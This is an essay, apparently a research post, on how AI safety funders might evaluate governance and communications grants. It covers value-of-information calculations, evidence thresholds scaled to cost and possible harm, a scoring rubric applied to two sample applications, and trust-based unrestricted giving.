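In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money, argued publicly that the main AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most governance grants. Several of these funders had turned the group down, citing doubts about its political skills or better opportunities elsewhere, but their letters contained no scores or benchmarks. The group had never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to bills its donors expected for $2 million.

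The critic had helped run public funding rounds for homelessness services, where independent judges scored applications on a published rubric. For instance, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The critic wanted AI safety funders to use a similar system, but to be able to overrule the scores if they explained why in writing.

The main complaint is fair, although a rejected applicant has an obvious interest in this argument and some of the funders did publish criteria. An applicant can't plan for a standard that nobody has stated, and a donor can't tell whether staff applied the same standard to a research group and an advertising campaign. The comparison with homelessness is weaker, because an inspector can count apartments, but a rubric for a film has to rely largely on opinions, which don't become more reliable when they're written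 as numbers.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* argues for informal judgment. Demanding strong evidence rules out most new work, and demanding consensus filters out unusual ideas. Specialists can act before an opportunity becomes obvious, and Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. Staff still consider the best and worst plausible results, record forecasts and check them later, and don't fund a project unless they're sure what success would look like.

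Grantmakers also have reason to doubt attempts to calculate everything. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimated how much useful research several events would produce per million dollars. As the model included more factors, its estimate for one conference social event rose from 34,000 quality-adjusted years of research to 394,000, then fell to 29,000. Taken literally, even the lowest of these figures would favor the social event over directly funding a scientist, which scored 170. The Center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and said that the model should support decisions, not determine them.

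Funders who rely on informal judgment can also cite impressive numbers. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting. Its regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another and won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its share would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its regranting budget to date. But this calculation measures success by another funder's later grant, and Manifund chose the example after seeing how hundreds of grants had turned out.

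A funder can keep using informal judgment and still check how good it is. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* recommends agreeing on indicators in writing before sending the money, asking the grantee to estimate the probability of meeting each one, and scoring them once a year. It criticises a project report that presented 20 policy recommendations as a success. In a comment on the forum version, its author says that grantees could report on the example plan in under ten minutes, because each answer is "passed" or "didn't pass". Coefficient Giving already compares results with forecasts in at least one programme. Its *Going Bigger* reports that most of the groups it funds to raise money for effective charities are meeting or exceeding Coefficient Giving's original forecasts.

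### When a test is worth its cost

*Value of information* is how much a funder expects a test to improve their decision, measured in money. A test that can't change the decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose a funder is considering a $1 million advertising campaign. By the funder's own estimates, the campaign has a 50% chance of producing results worth $2.5 million to it, a 30% chance of producing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing $2 million of harm.

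average result = (0.5 × $2.5 million) − (0.2 × $2 million) − $1 million = −$150,000

Without more evidence, the funder should decline. Now suppose it can run a test that passes 80% of good campaigns and 20% of useless or harmful ones, and the funder pays only for campaigns that pass.

| True result | Chance | Gain or loss after the $1 million cost | Chance of passing | Contribution to the average |
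|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $2.5 million | 50% | +$1.5 million | 80% | +$600,000 |
| Worth nothing | 30% | −$1 million | 20% | −$60,000 |
| $2 million of harm | 20% | −$3 million | 20% | −$120,000 |
| All results | 100% | | 50% | +$420,000 |

Declining is worth $0, so being able to test first is worth $420,000. If the test costs $60,000, the funder gains $360,000 on average.

For a $20,000 grant with the same odds, all the sums are 50 times smaller, so the test is worth about $8,400. A funder who paid $60,000 for it would waste most of the money. The test is worth its cost only if the grant is above about $143,000 or if one result settles whether to fund several smaller grants. If it settled the decision for eight similar $20,000 grants, it would be worth about $67,200.

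The 80% accuracy figure is a guess, but the decision to test the $1 million campaign doesn't depend on it much, because the $60,000 test is worth buying if it is right more than about 58% of the time. What the test measures matters more. If it measures only persuasion, and harmful campaigns are as persuasive as good ones, 80% of both will pass. The value of the test then falls from $420,000 to $60,000, which is exactly what it costs.

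A good track record can make a test unnecessary. If the funder were 90% sure that the campaign would produce $2.5 million of value, and otherwise expected it to produce nothing, a failed test would still leave a 69% chance of success. The funder should make the grant whether the test succeeds or fails, so it shouldn't pay for the test.

### Why possible harm should raise the standard

If a campaign costs $1 million and achieves nothing, the funder loses $1 million. If it turns one political party against safety testing, the loss could be many times larger, and most of it would fall on people other than the funder.

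Suppose the harm in the worst case were $20 million instead of $2 million. A funder that paid for every campaign that passed the 80% test would lose $300,000 on average, because the harm from the few bad campaigns that passed would exceed the benefit from all the good ones. The funder should therefore decline even campaigns that pass, unless it can find a test that is right more than about 86% of the time. A funder needs better evidence when the possible harm is greater, even if the price of the campaign stays the same.

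This also means that some cheap grants need careful review, even though a funder who looked only at the budget would approve them without it. A $20,000 series of private briefings for military officials might have a 5% chance of doing $2 million of harm by encouraging a race to build more powerful AI. The expected harm is $100,000, five times the cost of the grant.

Someone other than the applicant should estimate the worst case, because applicants believe in the project and want the money. At Coefficient Giving, the communications team already advises grantmakers on the risks of potential grants.

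### Three levels of evidence

Funders can use the same arithmetic to estimate the grant sizes at which standards should rise. A simple message test, which shows drafts to a few hundred people, might cost $10,000 and be right 65% of the time. With the campaign's original odds, it is worth about 17% of the grant, so it pays for itself on grants above about $58,000. A full evaluation that costs $200,000 and is right 80% of the time pays for itself above about $476,000. These figures round to thresholds of $50,000 and $500,000.

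| | Small | Middling | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or worst plausible harm, whichever is greater | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | Over $500,000 |
| Evidence before most of the money goes out | Track record, a stated theory of change and a quick check for serious harm | Also a message test that includes sceptics, and recorded forecasts | Also a test with a control group, an outside evaluator and a written review of harms |
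| Evidence afterwards | A short call | A score for each forecast | A follow-up survey and published results |

The worst plausible harm means the worst harm that a sensible critic would take seriously, since almost any film could conceivably do enormous damage. The thresholds also depend on the odds, which are made up. A funder who knows a team well can ask for less evidence. If a funder's staff disagree strongly about a proposal, the funder should ask for more, because a test is more likely to change the decision.

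### A rubric and two grants

Funders can use a short rubric to apply these standards without claiming to measure a film's effect on the risk of catastrophe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* are a useful model because they include how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. The rubric below gives zero points to an application that doesn't reach the first level.

| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
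|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Names a general goal | Names an audience and the change expected in it | Also says what result would count as failure |
| Track record | The team has finished similar work | That work reached its intended audience | Outside evidence shows that it changed what people knew or did |
| Quality and accuracy | One qualified reviewer approves | Separate reviewers approve the craft and the facts | A critic has also checked it, and the team has answered |
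| Additionality | The team reports no other funding | Other likely funders confirm that they won't pay | Most similar projects that the funder rejected never appeared |
| Evidence of effect | A test audience liked it | A message test included sceptics | A control-group test included a later follow-up |

Possible harm gets a separate check because, if it were one score in a total, a persuasive campaign's high scores on other criteria could hide a serious danger.

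A funder might receive two applications. A director whose last film did well at festivals asks for $40,000 to make a short fiction film about a family firm that hands one decision after another to an AI system, until nobody can take them back. An advocacy group asks for $3 million for national advertisements supporting compulsory outside testing of AI systems. The group has run a message test, but it hasn't tested the finished advertisements against a control group.

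| Criterion | Film's score | Minimum for a small grant | Campaign's score | Minimum for a large grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Track record | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quality and accuracy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Additionality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence of effect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | | 12 | |
| Check for harm | Nothing serious found | Quick check | Not done | Written review |

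The film scores lower in total, but it is the one to fund now because it meets every minimum for a small grant and the funder could not lose much more than $40,000. Afterwards, the director could ask a hundred viewers what they thought the film was about, at almost no cost.

The funder should have the campaign tested before paying for all of it. It could offer $200,000 for an outside evaluator to test the advertisements on Democrats and Republicans, survey both groups again after a month, and write the review of harms. The funder would release the rest if support rose overall and didn't fall in either party.

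Several people should score each application separately, since one reviewer's score is mostly noise. The funder should also be able to overrule the rubric, as the 2025 critic proposed, and should record each time it does. If the grants it made against the scores do better than the others after a few years, the rubric needs changing.

### What evaluation costs

The most visible burden is on applicants' time. Suppose 100 people compete for ten grants of $20,000, and each spends 20 hours on the process. At $50 an hour, they spend $100,000 worth of time competing for $200,000. If instead all 100 spend one hour on a short form, 30 spend four hours on a full proposal, and only 12 go through a 20-hour investigation, the total falls to $23,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* introduced short first proposals for this reason. The foundation had previously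 asked every applicant for a full proposal. Funders could save grantees more time by agreeing on the same indicators, so that a studio with four donors writes one report.

Testing can also damage the work. A writer whose payment depends on a test audience's answers will be tempted to have a character explain the message aloud. This can be acceptable in an advertisement but may spoil a drama. A funder should choose an artist whose judgment it trusts and use audience tests only to decide how much to spend on promotion. Testing journalism for persuasion would breach the editorial firewall.

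Evaluation also favours projects whose results are easy to count. A campaign can report its email count within a week, while a novel that leads one reader into AI safety research may have no visible result for ten years. The rubric reduces this bias for small grants by requiring no evidence of effect. The bias remains at higher levels, so a funder may want to set aside part of its budget for long-term work that it judges only by quality and forecasts of influence.

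AI safety funders' main worry about evaluation is delay. Someone who thinks dangerous AI could arrive within three years will be reluctant to spend six months on an evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round, though it also offers faster "Speculation Grants", which most recipients get within a month of approval. Manifund says it can pay a grantee in under a week.

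The funder can include delay in the same calculation. In the $1 million example, waiting for the $60,000 test makes sense unless the delay would cut the value of a successful campaign from $2.5 million to less than $1.6 million. A ten-week wait would rarely do that to a campaign about AI in general, but it could make a campaign about next month's vote worthless. The funder would then have to choose between declining and paying without a test, and on these odds it should decline. Short timelines are a good reason to speed up small grants, but a weaker reason to skip the review of a campaign that could do lasting harm, because they also leave less time to repair the harm.

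### The case for unrestricted money

Many nonprofits would prefer a funder to choose them carefully, give them unrestricted money and then leave them alone. Supporters of this approach, which they call *trust-based* funding, argue that people close to the work know best how to spend the money, and that small restricted grants keep staff busy writing reports and prevent them from planning ahead.

The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has tested this on a large scale, giving away more than $19 billion by early 2025, mostly as large gifts that recipients could spend as they liked. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research group, followed recipients for three years. The median gift was $5 million. Other funders had predicted that recipients would grow too fast and then face a "financial cliff" when the money ran out, but most of the recipient leaders surveyed didn't expect one.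 About nine in ten said the gift had strengthened their organisation's long-term finances.

This is good evidence that large unrestricted gifts needn't destabilise a well-run organisation, but much weaker evidence that they do more good than restricted ones. It comes mostly from the recipients, who have a strong incentive to praise a donor who gave them $5 million and asked for little in return, and it includes no comparison between their results and what the same money would have achieved under stricter conditions.

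Scott's giving also involved evaluation, but most of it came before the gift, when it places the least burden on successful applicants. In 2020, her advisers considered 6,490 organisations and studied 822 of them more closely. They funded 384 and put the other 438 on hold, some because they had too little evidence of impact or unproven managers. In a later open call, applicants scored one another's proposals, and an outside panel then scored the best of them.

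That approach suits an AI safety studio or newsroom with years of good work, and it fits the advice to judge advocates instead of single campaigns. It suits a new group much less, because there is little past work to examine. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for unrestricted support than for single projects, and expected a group's plans to resemble its past successes. Reputation may also become easier to fake as more money arrives. *We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* argues that a field that relies on reputation, discretionary grants and reports written afterwards will attract people who know how to exploit them.

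Unrestricted money also creates a gap in the checks for harm. A trusted group could spend its grant on a $3 million advertising campaign that the funder would not have approved without a test. The funder can address this by adding one sentence to the grant agreement that asks the group to arrange an outside review before spending more than $500,000 on any single campaign. All other decisions can stay with the group.
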